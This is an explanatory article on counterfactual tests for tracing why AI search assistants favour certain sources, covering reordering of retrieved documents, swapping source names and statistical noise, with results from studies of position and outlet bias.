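# Counterfactual tests for finding the cause of an AI system's source bias

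## What a source skew is, where it can arise and what a counterfactual test shows

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude answer many questions by searching the web, reading some of the pages they find and citing a few of them. They cite some sites often and others almost never. A source skew is an observed imbalance in the sources a system retrieves, selects or cites, whatever its cause. A counterfactual test is a way to look for the cause by changing one input or component of the system, holding the rest fixed and comparing the outcomes.

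The Chinese search company Baidu provides an example of source skew. In June and July 2026, Li, Guan and colleagues translated 500 questions that people had typed into Bing into Chinese and sent them to Baidu and Google (*Auditing Source Exposure in Baidu and Google AI Search*, 2026). They recorded which sites appeared in the AI-written overviews on the results pages. On Baidu, one host accounted for 27.1% of all appearances, while the top host on Google accounted for 6.6% for the same questions. Baidu's most visible hosts were mostly its own, including its encyclopedia and its question-and-answer site.

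Baidu may well be promoting its own properties, but the skew could have other causes. Rival publishers might block Baidu's crawler, the program that collects pages for its index. The model that writes the overviews might have learned in training to treat Baidu's encyclopedia as the standard reference. The choice of questions could also be responsible, since 325 of the 500 were general-knowledge questions, which encyclopedias are meant to answer. Language is hard to rule out too, because Baidu produced only 20 overviews for the 500 English originals, so Li and colleagues could not separate the effect of the platform from the effect of the language.

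Comparisons between whole products usually can't isolate the cause of a source skew. Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Answer Bubbles*, sent 11,000 questions to several systems and found that an OpenAI model with web search shared only about a quarter of its 100 most cited domains with Google Search. The two systems differ in nearly everything that could explain this. Yang (2025), in *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems*, found that in data from spring 2025, models from the same provider cited much the same news outlets, while models from different providers did not. The cause is therefore probably something that a provider's models have in common, but that could be a search index, a set of publisher deals or a training recipe.

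### From question to citation

Four parties affect which sources an AI system cites. The user asks the question, the developer trains the model, and the deployer puts the model into a product and chooses its instructions, search tools and content deals. Third parties, such as publishers, affect which sources are available. OpenAI and Google are both developer and deployer of their main assistants, but a company that builds a product on someone else's model is only the deployer.

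1. The user words the question. The product may then add to it. OpenAI's *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, a help page, gives the case of a vegan in San Francisco who asks for nearby restaurants: if ChatGPT has saved those facts in memory, it may search for vegan restaurants in that city. The user controls the wording and can change the memory and location settings.

2. The deployer supplies a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. It also configures the search tool. With Anthropic's *Web search tool* a deployer can restrict Claude to a list of allowed domains or exclude a list of blocked ones, and can use the system prompt to make Claude search more or less readily. A list of allowed domains produces a total skew all by itself.

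3. The model decides whether to search and writes the queries. Google calls the resulting set of searches a query fan-out: a question about a weedy lawn might produce one query about the best herbicides and another about removing weeds without chemicals, and those two will not bring back the same sites. The developer's training governs this step, within whatever the deployer has instructed. If the model does not search, it falls back on its prior, meaning what it already believes about a source or brand before it reads any retrieved page. Tannenbaum (2026), in *From Prompt to Recommendation*, a study from a company that measures brands' visibility in AI answers, treats this as a separate route, because ChatGPT named well-known brands even in answers without a single citation.

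4. The index has to hold the page, and the system has to have permission to use it. Site owners have a veto here. According to OpenAI's overview of its crawlers, a site can admit the crawler that feeds ChatGPT's search and refuse the one that gathers training data, or the reverse. Google requires that a site be included in its generative search features before they can show it. The deployer can add material by contract: OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT search*, the product's launch announcement, listed content supplied directly by partners alongside outside search providers.

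5. Search software ranks the pages. A retriever finds candidate documents for the query, and a reranker often reorders them. Whoever runs this retrieval backend (the index together with the ranking software) controls the step. At Google that is the deployer, whose AI features rely on its core Search ranking. ChatGPT sometimes sends its queries to other search companies, so a third party does part of the ranking. Site owners also push on the ranking from outside, by optimizing their pages or by planting new ones.

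6. The model selects among the pages it receives. This depends on the developer's training and on how the model reads a long input. Recent versions of Anthropic's tool complicate the step, because Claude can write and run code that filters the results before they reach the text it reads. A source can therefore drop out before the point at which most tests start looking.

7. The model attaches citations to its sentences. Selvam and Ghosh (2026), in *CITECHOICE*, recorded an agent that retrieved a median of 12 documents per question and cited six. A citation is a visible credit and does not prove that the model relied on the page. A page can also shape an answer and get no credit.

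Research agents search many times before they answer. *Search Shapes Conclusions* (2026) describes how the documents an agent opens early change its later queries, its later selections and when it stops searching. A small advantage for one source in the first search can then grow, and a tester who looks only at the final citations will not see where that advantage began.

A skew has five possible causes: the deployer's choices, the actions of third parties, the model's training, the way the model reads its input, and the user's wording. Several can act at once. They can also interact, so that the effect of one depends on whether another is present. In that case, there may be no unique way to divide the skew among them.

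### Training and the model itself

The cause of a source skew lies in training if different data or rewards would remove the skew, and in the model itself if the skew comes from the architecture or the way the model reads, and so persists across training data. Researchers could test which is the case by retraining the same architecture on different data and training different architectures on the same data.

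Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, did this for retrievers' known tendency to score a document higher when the relevant passage comes early in it. They took eight pretrained models with varied architectures and trained each one four times, with the relevant passage always at the beginning, always in the middle, always at the end, or evenly spread across positions. All eight came to favor whichever position the data had favored, and training on evenly spread positions cut the sensitivity to position by 56 to 87%. This is strong evidence that the training data is a cause of the bias, though some tendencies from the architecture or earlier pretraining persisted in some models.

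Other experiments found that architecture also plays a part. *Lost in the Middle* (2025), a study of list recall, trained two models on the same task. A recurrent network, which processes its input in order, strongly favored the first items of a list, while T5, which can look in both directions, did not. In most current language models, a likely cause is the causal mask, which lets each word draw only on the words before it. But in the small models studied in *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025), the mask only made a bias toward the beginning easy to learn, and the bias appeared only when the training data rewarded it. A bias can therefore depend on data and architecture together, in which case even someone who controls both can't attribute it to just one.

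In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) separated the effects of two training stages: pretraining, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, and finetuning, in which it learns to follow instructions. Their method, cross-tuning, finetunes a copy of each pretrained model on each model's finetuning dataset. They repeated every combination with three random seeds because results vary slightly between training runs. Across 32 cognitive biases, such as sensitivity to how a choice is framed, models resembled those with the same pretraining more than those with the same finetuning data. The two main models, OLMo and T5, also differ in architecture, which could explain some of the resemblance, but the pattern held for Llama 2 and Mistral, whose architectures are much closer. None of the 32 biases is a source preference, so the study offers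 a useful method but only weak evidence about citations.

Itzhak and colleagues needed open models with published training data. Someone testing ChatGPT or Gemini from outside works with one finished set of weights (the numbers that training produced) and can change only the input. Because those weights reflect both architecture and training, such a test can show that the model causes a skew but usually can't show which of the two is responsible. Preferences for a named outlet are a partial exception. No architecture contains the name Reuters, so a model that favors Reuters by name must have learned to do so, but the test can't show from which data or at which stage.

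### Measuring the effect of one change

Let $F$ be the factor under test, with two settings $a$ and $b$, and let $R$ stand for everything else: the question, the system prompt, the retrieved pages and their order. The effect of the change on a given source is the difference between its citation rates under the two settings:

$$\Delta = P(\text{cited} \mid \mathrm{do}(F=a),\, R=r) \;-\; P(\text{cited} \mid \mathrm{do}(F=b),\, R=r)$$

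The "do" means that the tester set $F$ to that value instead of finding cases that already had it. The two methods can give different results, as they did for document position. Selvam and Ghosh found that documents in first place were cited 42.3 percentage points more often than documents in fifth place. But search engines put better pages first, and when Selvam and Ghosh moved the same document up or down, the effect was 7.9 points in one experiment and zero in another.

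With $n$ questions and several runs of each, the estimate is the average of the paired differences,

$$\hat{\Delta} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\bar{Y}_{i,a} - \bar{Y}_{i,b}\right)$$

where $\bar{Y}_{i,a}$ is the share of runs of question $i$ under setting $a$ in which the source received a citation.

The tester chooses what goes into $R$, and this choice changes what the result means. Suppose a tester rewrites the system prompt. If the model then searches again, the difference includes the new queries and the pages they return. If the tester replays the old pages, the difference covers only how the model uses them. Both are legitimate effects of the prompt, and they can differ. Selvam and Ghosh froze the whole transcript up to the final answer, so their results cannot show whether a publisher's edits to a page would also change how often a search finds it.

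Testers can change $F$ in several ways. Masking hides the source's name and address from the model. If the skew remains, it does not depend on the visible name, although the model might still recognize an outlet by its style. A label swap exchanges the source names on two items without changing their content. Permutation shows the model the same documents in different orders. Component replacement changes one part of the system, such as the search index or the model, and keeps the rest.

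Testers can't change some suspected causes. For example, nobody outside Baidu can give its overviews a different index. One fallback is matching, in which the tester compares items that are alike in everything measured except the suspected cause. Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompt and found that a brand was mentioned far more often in runs that cited its website. He rightly calls this observational, since some runs could have happened to use queries closer to the brand's business, making both the citation and the mention more likely.

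A natural experiment is often better. This is a change that the researcher did not make but that alters one suspected cause, such as a publisher blocking OpenAI's search crawler on a known date. OpenAI says its search results take about 24 hours to adjust, and the training crawler has a separate setting, so search access can change while the model stays the same. However, the publisher's reason for acting on that date may have changed other things too.

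Asking the model why it cited a source is not on this list, because the reply is just another output, written after the event, and gives no second condition to compare. A model that cites Reuters may give reliability as the reason, but it could give the same reason if the real cause were a blocked competitor. It generally has no information about pages missing from the index or about its deployer's contracts. Its explanation can still be a useful hypothesis. If the stated reason is reliability, the tester can mask the source's name and see whether the citation goes away. Logs are a better place to start. Anthropic's tool can return the queries, search results and citations as separate records, so the tester can see at which step a source dropped out, though not why.

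### Reruns and the noise floor

Language models choose their words partly at random, and live search results change from hour to hour, so the same test run twice gives different citations. The size of that difference is the noise floor, and an effect means little unless it is larger than the noise floor.

The noise floor, meaning how much citations vary when nothing in the test has changed, is high. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated 120 answers from the same frozen pages, 15% of them switched between citing and not citing the document under study. Live search adds more variation. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) repeated identical queries daily and at ten-minute intervals, and found that many apparent differences between domains were within the noise. *From Stochastic to Stable* (2026), which continues that work, reports the overlap between the sources cited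 in repeated runs (shared sources as a fraction of all sources cited in either run) as about 0.30 for Gemini, 0.40 for OpenAI's SearchGPT and 0.50 for Perplexity. Both papers come from the business of measuring AI visibility, which has an interest in selling repeated measurements, but Selvam and Ghosh also found that citations vary between identical runs.

Some arithmetic shows what this does to a test. Say a source gets a citation in 60 of 100 runs with its name visible and in 50 of 100 with the name masked. Treating the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference is

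$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{100} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.07$$

so the 95% interval around the 10-point effect runs from about −4 to +24 points, and the masking may have done nothing. With 400 runs per setting the interval shrinks to roughly +3 to +17. Single decisions can be very unstable while the average is solid, because random flips go in both directions and mostly cancel.

Rerunning the same questions more times is no substitute for testing more questions. In Selvam and Ghosh's experiment on page formatting, randomness in generation accounted for about 45% of the variance in the measured effects. The rest came from real differences between questions, which only a larger set of questions averages out. In a live system, it also makes sense to alternate the two settings, since a tester who runs all of one on Monday and all of the other on Friday is also comparing two different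 versions of the web.

### A preference need not be a fault

A source preference, which is narrower than a skew, is a model's tendency to choose an item because of who published or sells it, with content and position held fixed. A label swap can show that a model has such a preference, but not whether the preference is bad.

If a news agency with a good record and an unknown blog published identically worded reports of an earthquake, a careful human reader would trust the agency's report more. The name is evidence about whether the report is true, and a model that uses this evidence serves its user. Favoring the name is less justified when the reader can check the content directly, as with a proof or a quotation from a public document. It is unjustified if the name does not predict accuracy, or if the model keeps favoring the name after better evidence is available.

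In Yang's audit of news citations, the systems rarely cited outlets that rating organizations score as low in quality, as most users would want, but they also leaned toward outlets whose audiences are on the political left. A preference for well-rated outlets might explain both patterns, or the lean might have a separate cause. Either way, citation counts alone can't show whether the lean is a fault. That judgment needs a standard, such as how accurate the favored outlets were on the questions asked, or whether equally accurate ones went uncited. A skew caused by something outside the model needs a similar standard. For example, a hospital that limits its assistant to a handful of medical sites creates an extreme skew on purpose, and its patients may be better off for it.

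## Shuffling the order of retrieved sources

When Selvam and Ghosh moved the same document up or down the list, most of the apparent advantage of first place disappeared, because search software also puts better pages first. Position and quality are confounded in a deployed system because they nearly always occur together, so citation counts can't separate their effects.

The overlap is only partial, because a model may not rely most on the documents ranked highest. In *Quantifying Retriever-Generator Alignment in RAG with Local Explanations*, Randl, Rocchietti and colleagues (2026) estimated how much each retrieved document contributed to an answer by running the model on different subsets of the documents. Three open models often ignored the top-ranked document and relied on one further down. But a tester can't tell from such a system's logs how much of a source's advantage comes from its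 place in the list. To measure that, the tester has to give the model the same pages in a different order.

Suppose a search tool always lists source A first and source B second, and the model cites A in 70% of its answers and B in 40%. When the tester reverses the order, the model cites each in 55%.

| | Citation rate when first | Citation rate when second |
|---|---|---|
| Source A | 70% | 55% |
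| Source B | 55% | 40% |

First place is worth 15 points to either source, and A does 15 points better than B in either place. The gap of 30 points in the deployed system therefore splits evenly:

$$70 - 40 = \underbrace{(70 - 55)}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{(55 - 40)}_{\text{content}} = 15 + 15$$

If the tool listed the two sources in random order, A would average 62.5% and B 47.5%, and the remaining 15-point gap would come from content alone.

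The split is clean because first place helps both sources equally. If the model cited A in 65% of answers when A came second, first place would add 5 points to A's citation rate and 15 to B's. Position would then account for 5 or 15 of the 30 points, depending on which source the tester moved.

### Full permutation, random shuffling and rotation

Full permutation means testing every order of the sources. There are $k!$ orders for $k$ sources: 2 for two sources, 6 for three, 24 for four, 120 for five and 40,320 for eight. In *Stable-RAG*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran all 120 orders of five documents, but considered this to require too much computation to do at scale.

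One way around the cost is to use only two sources. Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar (2026), in *What Gets Cited*, gave models pairs of product reviews in both orders and recorded which review the model cited first. Leaving out the terms for variation between test cases, their statistical model was

$$\operatorname{logit} P(\text{A cited first}) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 X$$

where $X$ is $+0.5$ if A is listed first and $-0.5$ if it is listed second. Since $X$ averages zero over the two orders, $\beta_0$ captures A's advantage in content and $\beta_1$ captures the effect of position.

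Random shuffling draws a new order for each run, so the tester can choose the number of runs. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed AI shopping agents eight products on a mock store page, in 500 random arrangements for each of eight product categories. Each product appeared in each position about 62 times, and a regression estimated how much each position affected the agents' choices. With few runs, products can be spread very unevenly across positions. In 16 random orders of eight products, for example, a given product has a 12% chance of never coming first.

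Cyclic rotation needs only $k$ runs. The tester starts from one order and moves the first source to the end each time:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | A | B | C | D |
| Run 2 | B | C | D | A |
| Run 3 | C | D | A | B |
| Run 4 | D | A | B | C |

This is a Latin square, a grid in which every source appears exactly once in each row and each column. Comparing the sources' averages over the four runs shows the effect of content, because each source has appeared in every position. Comparing the columns shows the effect of position. Song, Park and colleagues (2026) rotated the results of agents' own searches this way in *Source Preference in the Wild*.

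Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, did the same with lists of five interchangeable software tools, such as rival weather services. They summarized the position effect as

$$\delta_{\text{pos}} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|P_i - \frac{1}{K}\right|$$

where $K$ is the number of places in the list and $P_i$ is the share of choices that went to place $i$. The result is the share of choices that would have to move for every place to receive the same number. It was 0.17 for the largest Qwen3 model and 0.50 for DeepSeek-V3.2.

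Rotation barely changes which sources are neighbors. In the grid above, B comes directly after A in three of the four runs, and A never comes directly after B. This matters if a model processes a page differently depending on what came before it. Zhang and colleagues found that answers could change even when the document containing the answer stayed in first place and only the others moved. To address this, testers can start the rotation from a different random order for each question, or use a Latin square that also balances neighbors, such as ABDC, BCAD, CDBA and DACB, where every source directly follows every other source exactly once. The choice may not matter much in practice, since Blankenstein and colleagues got very similar results from rotated and random orders.

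Reordering sources is useful even when the tester isn't studying position, because a strong position bias can hide other preferences. *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) tested whether models favor certain kinds of source when two sources disagree, and showed every pair in both orders. Models with a stronger position bias tended to show a weaker source preference (a correlation of −0.4). If a model nearly always picks the first item, a source's name can affect few of its choices.

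### Citations move more than accuracy does

Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, used rotation to test OpenAI's GPT-5.4 nano and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, both of which are offered with web search. For each of 100 questions, they took eight real pages from earlier searches and showed the model each page's title and three most relevant paragraphs, under random identifiers. They ran all eight rotations with no rank labels, with rank labels that matched the order, and with rank labels unrelated to the order, then repeated every run once. This produced 9,600 answers across the two models, while testing every possible order would have required more than 48 million.

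OpenAI's model cited the same source in 60% of answers when the source came first and 43% when it came last. The estimated difference was 17.6 points (95% interval 15.1 to 20.3). Google's model cited a source in 57 to 59% of answers regardless of its position, and the estimated difference was −0.4 points, indistinguishable from zero. So language models don't necessarily have a position effect, and a tester can't assume that a result for one assistant applies to another. Both models are small, and larger ones in the same families might behave differently.

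Position explains only part of why ChatGPT's search favors its top results. Chen and Koudas found that, in live searches, the OpenAI model cited 43.8% of the pages ranked first and 12.2% of those ranked sixth to tenth. The 17.6 points cannot be subtracted from that drop because the live lists averaged 26 pages and the experimental ones had eight. But a page's original rank still predicted citations after the shuffling, so the ranking must also reflect something about the pages that the model responds to.

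Order has a much larger effect when the competing sources are nearly the same. In one test, Vishwakarma and colleagues at the software company Sprinklr gave six models two reviews that matched in facts and length, with invented brand names. All six cited the first-listed review first almost every time. This preference is less of a concern when the sources are equivalent, because the model has to pick one and either would do. Blankenstein and colleagues saw the same pattern with software tools, where position mattered most when no tool was a clear favorite. Order can also affect the answer itself when the evidence is balanced. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), models were more likely to keep their prior belief if the evidence supporting it came before an equal amount of evidence against it.

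The size of a position effect therefore depends on whether other retrieved sources contain similar information. A low position hurts a publisher more if its article closely resembles five others than if it has the only copy of a court ruling.

Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, seem to contradict all this. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means giving a model retrieved documents to answer from.) They first used an artificial setup, in which they moved one relevant passage among others that lacked the answer and rarely misled the model, and accuracy varied by up to 5 points. They then gave four open models the top five passages from real retrieval systems in ranked order, in reverse, at random, and in two orders designed to exploit the positions each model favored. None of the other orders produced accuracy significantly different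 from random order. Llama 3.3 70B, for example, answered 74.3% of questions correctly with the passages in ranked order and 74.6% with them shuffled.

The proposed explanation is that good retrievers also rank misleading passages highly. When retrievers matched passages by meaning, more than 60% of questions had at least one strongly misleading passage in the top ten. A favored position increases the influence of whatever passage is in it, which helps on some questions and hurts on others.

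Both results can be right, because Cuconasu and colleagues measured correct answers while Chen and Koudas measured which source the model credited. Suppose two pages give the right price for a broadband plan. If the model cites whichever comes first, swapping them moves the citation from one publisher to the other, but the answer stays correct. Cuconasu and colleagues also averaged over many questions, where the help that position gives to good passages and the help it gives to misleading ones can cancel out. Chen and Koudas avoided this by following each source separately through all eight positions.

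Deployers could spread any advantage of first place evenly among the sources by shuffling the list before the model reads it. Evidence from Cuconasu and colleagues suggests that shuffling a short list reduces accuracy little or not at all, but it is less clear whether this holds for a list of 26 pages.

### Reasoning models

In the best-known result on position, Nelson Liu and colleagues found in 2023 that models often missed a relevant document in the middle of a long input. This effect, which they called "lost in the middle", lowered GPT-3.5's accuracy by more than 20 points.

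Position bias is now much smaller. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, repeated the test with 20 documents and placed the only one containing the answer at five different positions. In English, the accuracy gap between the best and worst positions was 6.8 points for the small Qwen3-1.7B and 2.1 points for GPT-5.2, though with 500 questions at each position, some of that 2.1 could be chance. Most models still did slightly better when the document was at the beginning or end. Accuracy varied even less with position when DeepSeek's models used their thinking mode, in which they write out a long chain of reasoning before answering. In about two-thirds of the cases where thinking helped DeepSeek-V3.2, the ordinary mode had failed to reconcile conflicting documents or to pick out the most relevant one.

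Reasoning can increase position bias instead of reducing it. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested four small models on economic choices with and without written reasoning. With reasoning, the estimated position bias grew in size in all four models and reversed direction in one.

The results probably disagree because only one of the tasks had right answers. If exactly one document contains the answer, a model that reasons for longer is more likely to find it, wherever it is in the order. When two options are both acceptable, there is no right answer to find, and the model's reasoning may just justify the option it was already leaning toward. Choosing which of several adequate pages to cite is usually closer to the second task. Kimi K2 Thinking, a reasoning model, was one of the six models that nearly always cited the first-listed review in the experiment by Vishwakarma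 and colleagues, which is consistent with this explanation.

Order can also affect a model even when it answers correctly. In *Tampered ML* (2026), models compared the original design of a machine-learning experiment with a flawed version. Claude Opus 4.6 caught 92% of the flaws but showed one of the most visible order effects. Several models were less confident and reasoned for longer when the original came second, even on items they got right in both orders. A test that records only final answers would miss these differences.

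Telling the model to ignore order doesn't seem to be enough either. When Allouah and colleagues told their shopping agents to do so, the effect of position did not shrink significantly.

### Where position effects come from

Position effects can change between versions of a model. Allouah and colleagues found that a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash favored products in the bottom row of the page, while the official release favored the top row. Outsiders can't tell what Google changed between the two, but the reversal makes it unlikely that the direction of the effect is a fixed consequence of how language models work. Testers also have to repeat the measurement after each update because of this.

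The best evidence on where position bias comes from is from retrievers, and it concerns the position of the relevant passage within a document. Yu and colleagues studied dense retrievers, which turn the question and each document into lists of numbers and score how similar the two lists are. All eight of their models came to favor whichever position their training data had favored. The researchers tested this by moving the relevant passage to ten evenly spaced positions within a document and leaving the rest of the text unchanged. For the two models they reported in detail, retrievers trained on early passages gave the highest score when the passage was in the first position, and retrievers trained on late passages did so when it was in the ninth. For one of these models, ModernBERT-base, training on evenly spread positions cut the gap between the best and worst positions by about 90%.

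The position of the training passages had a large effect on search quality. On a standard measure of ranking quality that runs from 0 to 1, Qwen3-0.6B scored 0.67 on passages early in the document after training on early passages, but 0.42 after training on late ones. On late passages, it scored 0.41 after training on early passages and 0.70 after training on late ones.

Yu and colleagues suggest that the retrievers learn a shortcut, because training rewards any feature that separates the right document from the wrong ones. If the relevant passage is nearly always at the top, a retriever can score better by giving extra weight to the top of every document, and it has less need to match the content further down. Ordinary training data encourages this because news articles put the main facts first, and the relevant passages in MS MARCO, a widely used set of search questions, also tend to come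 early. The shortcut is a hypothesis, but it fits what happened when the researchers changed the training data.

A developer who picks a retriever by its score on a standard benchmark such as FEVER could end up with a more biased one. In this fact-checking test, the evidence is mostly near the beginning of the document, and the retrievers trained on early passages scored 0.49 on average, compared with 0.36 for the evenly trained ones. The evenly trained ones did better on SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out.

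A retriever with this bias can skew the sources before the answering model receives them. A news article that states the answer in its first paragraph would rank above a journal article that gives the same answer on page six. Shuffling the retrieved list wouldn't reveal this, because the journal article might not be on the list. How much this happens in commercial search is unclear, since the retrievers in the experiment were small and trained on synthetic questions about Wikipedia articles. In Chen and Koudas's data, the paragraph that best matched the questions was typically 45% of the way down a cited page, which is further down than a strong bias toward openings would produce, but the data cover only pages that were cited.

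There is no equally clean experiment on training data for the models that write the answers, but some evidence suggests that the prompt can contribute to position effects. When Li and colleagues added five worked examples to a multiple-choice test, the accuracy gap between answer positions rose from 1.6 to 10.1 points for DeepSeek-V3.2. They note that the correct answers in such examples may be unevenly distributed among the positions. A deployer who puts examples in a system prompt could unintentionally create a position effect in the same way.

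### Who chose the order, and why the content wins

In the example with sources A and B, shuffling shows that 15 points of A's lead come from being first, but not why A was first. The ranking software may have scored A as more relevant, the deployer may have set it to promote A, or A's owner may have optimized the page to rank well. The model responds to first place the same way in all three cases, but responsibility for A's advantage differs. Finding out why A was first requires testing the ranking itself, for example by changing the search index or the deployer's settings and checking whether A moves.

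Shuffling a fixed list can also understate the effect of order in a research agent, because it doesn't capture how early results influence later searches.

The other 15 points are called content, but they include everything that moves with the source when the tester reorders the list: the wording, the date, how well the page fits the question, and the publisher's name. A model might cite A because its article is more detailed or because it carries a famous newspaper's name, and both causes could produce the same citation rates in every position. The tester needs a label swap to separate them.

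## Swapping the names on news stories and papers

In the example with sources A and B, 15 points of A's lead remained after the tester shuffled the list. A label swap shows how much of that lead comes from A's article and how much from A's name. Suppose the tester exchanges the two names and gets these citation rates before and after, averaged over both orders:

| | With A's name | With B's name |
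|---|---|---|
| A's article | 62.5% | 52.5% |
| B's article | 57.5% | 47.5% |

Either article scores 10 points higher under A's name than under B's, and A's article scores 5 points higher than B's under either name. Together, these differences account for the 15-point gap.

More generally, let $T$ be the advantage that A's article gets from its text and $N$ the advantage it gets from its name. The two advantages add up under the true names and work against each other after the swap, so the gaps between the two articles are

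$$G_{\text{true}} = T + N, \qquad G_{\text{swap}} = T - N$$

and therefore

$$T = \frac{G_{\text{true}} + G_{\text{swap}}}{2}, \qquad N = \frac{G_{\text{true}} - G_{\text{swap}}}{2}$$

In the table, the gap goes from +15 to −5, which gives $T = 5$ and $N = 10$. The formulas assume that a name helps both articles equally, which isn't always true.

A tester who only cares about the names can start from two texts with the same content:

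1. Prepare two versions of one story with the same facts and similar length. For a product listing the text can be identical, since many shops sell the same item, but two newspapers rarely print the same article word for word.
2. Put outlet A's name on version 1 and outlet B's name on version 2, and ask the model to choose one.
3. Exchange the names and ask again.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with the versions in the opposite order.
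5. Do this for many stories and for every pair of outlets.

Each pair of outlets produces four choices per story. A model that favors outlet A's name picks A all four times, while a model that follows the text or the position picks A twice. Song and colleagues crossed names and order in the same way when they tested agents on search results.

The tester can then calculate a preference rate for each outlet. If $w_{ij}$ is the number of times the model chose outlet $i$ over outlet $j$, the rate is the share of its comparisons that outlet $i$ won:

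$$P_i = \frac{\sum_{j \neq i} w_{ij}}{\sum_{j \neq i} (w_{ij} + w_{ji})}$$

The rates must average 50%, and each source's rate depends on which other sources are on the list. Reuters would get a higher rate if the tester added 20 tabloids.

### Asking about outlets and choosing between articles

*In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (Khan, Amani and colleagues, 2026) calculated these rates for 12 models from six developers. The models, which include GPT-4.1 Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi-4, all date from 2024 or early 2025, and most are small, so the rates may not hold for the assistants people use now.

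Khan and colleagues gave each model two kinds of test. In the direct test, they gave it only the names of two outlets and had it rank them by journalistic standards. In the indirect test, they gave it two AI-written versions of the same news story, each under an outlet's name, and had it choose the one it would publish. They did the same with scientific papers, using two paraphrases of one abstract under the names of two journals or conferences, and with products, using one description and price under the names of two online shops.

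The table shows the spread of the preference rates as a standard deviation in percentage points. Zero means every name won half of its comparisons. A model that always followed one strict ranking of the names would score just over 29.

| Model | News outlets, direct | News outlets, indirect | Shops, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 29.0 | 18.1 | 18.3 |
| Phi-4 | 29.2 | 19.6 | 20.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 28.4 | 19.0 | 1.4 |
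| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.7 | 7.6 | 0.0 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.7 | 10.7 | 0.0 |

When asked directly, most models ranked news outlets in a nearly strict order. When there was an article to read, the names had less influence, and they had little influence on Qwen2.5 1.5B. A model that always picked the item in the same position would score exactly zero, so the zeros for shops probably don't mean that these models weighed the shops equally.

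The direct test can also get the order of the outlets wrong. Khan and colleagues found that the agreement between a model's direct and indirect rankings varied widely. Schuster, Gautam and Markert made a similar comparison in *Whose Facts Win?*, using 13 models and 15 pairs of source types. In 139 of the 195 cases, the model, when asked which source was more credible, stated a preference in the same direction as the one its behavior showed, but stronger. In 38, it stated a significant preference in the opposite direction. A tester can't rely on asking a model which sources it trusts to find out which ones it favors.

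Preferences also depended on the subject. The *New England Journal of Medicine* won 96% of its comparisons when the papers were about health and 19% when they were about computer vision. Best Buy, an electronics chain, won 97% of comparisons for electronics and 51% for groceries. This is mostly sensible, since a medical journal's name is poor evidence about the quality of a computer vision paper. It also means that ranking a model's preferred sources by their average across subjects can be misleading. Some preferences were harder to defend. For papers on computational linguistics, models ranked *Symmetry*, a physics and mathematics journal, above a specialist workshop on machine translation.

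Khan and colleagues also replaced the names with credentials, to see whether models favored better ones. Models consistently favored journals with a higher h5-index, a measure of how often other papers cite a journal's recent articles. They were much less consistent about an outlet's age and popularity. Results differed depending on whether an outlet was described by its founding year or its age, although both give the same information. GPT-4.1 Mini seemed to favor outlets with fewer followers on X when asked directly, but outlets with more followers when choosing between articles.

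### Left-leaning outlets and left-leaning articles

Several audits, including Yang's, have found that AI systems cite left-leaning news outlets more than right-leaning ones. The systems might favor left-leaning content, or they might favor certain outlets that happen to lean left. Citation counts look the same either way, because left-leaning outlets mostly publish left-leaning content.

To separate these explanations, Khan and colleagues used 3,855 news events from AllSides, a site that collects coverage of the same event from the left, center and right. They gave the model one article from each side, in every order across the trials, and asked it to choose the one with the best journalistic standards. They tested six conditions: source names hidden, names shown, names shown with an instruction not to be biased, and three swaps in which two of the three sides exchanged names.

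Showing the names substantially changed which articles the models chose, and most models favored left-leaning and centrist outlets. Swapping the names shifted the choices again, and the models often chose right-leaning articles that carried the name of a left-leaning or centrist outlet. The smaller models chose more evenly, consistent with their weak preferences in the earlier tests. The text still had some influence, and Khan and colleagues describe the names as adding to an existing skew against right-leaning articles.

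Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, used a task closer to what a search assistant does. They collected 1,340 pairs of articles published in 2024 from AllSides. Each pair had one left-leaning and one right-leaning article about the same event. GPT-4o wrote a question that both articles could answer, and the model under test had to answer it and cite exactly one of the two. The researchers presented each pair in both orders and repeated the whole experiment five times.

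They measured the lean as

$$\text{CPI} = \frac{L - R}{L + R} \times 100$$

where $L$ and $R$ are the numbers of citations to the left-leaning and right-leaning articles. The index follows the article, so after a swap, $L$ still counts citations to the left-leaning text even though it now carries a right-leaning outlet's name. The last two columns below apply the formulas for $T$ and $N$ to these results.

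| Model | True names | No names | Swapped names | Text ($T$) | Name ($N$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 6.8 | 2.1 | −0.7 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 5.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.7 | 1.4 | −4.7 | 1.0 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 5.0 | 1.2 | −2.8 | 1.1 | 3.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 10.6 | 4.1 | −3.3 | 3.7 | 7.0 |

All five models slightly favored the left-leaning article under the true names. The highest index, 10.6, means that 55% of citations went to that article.

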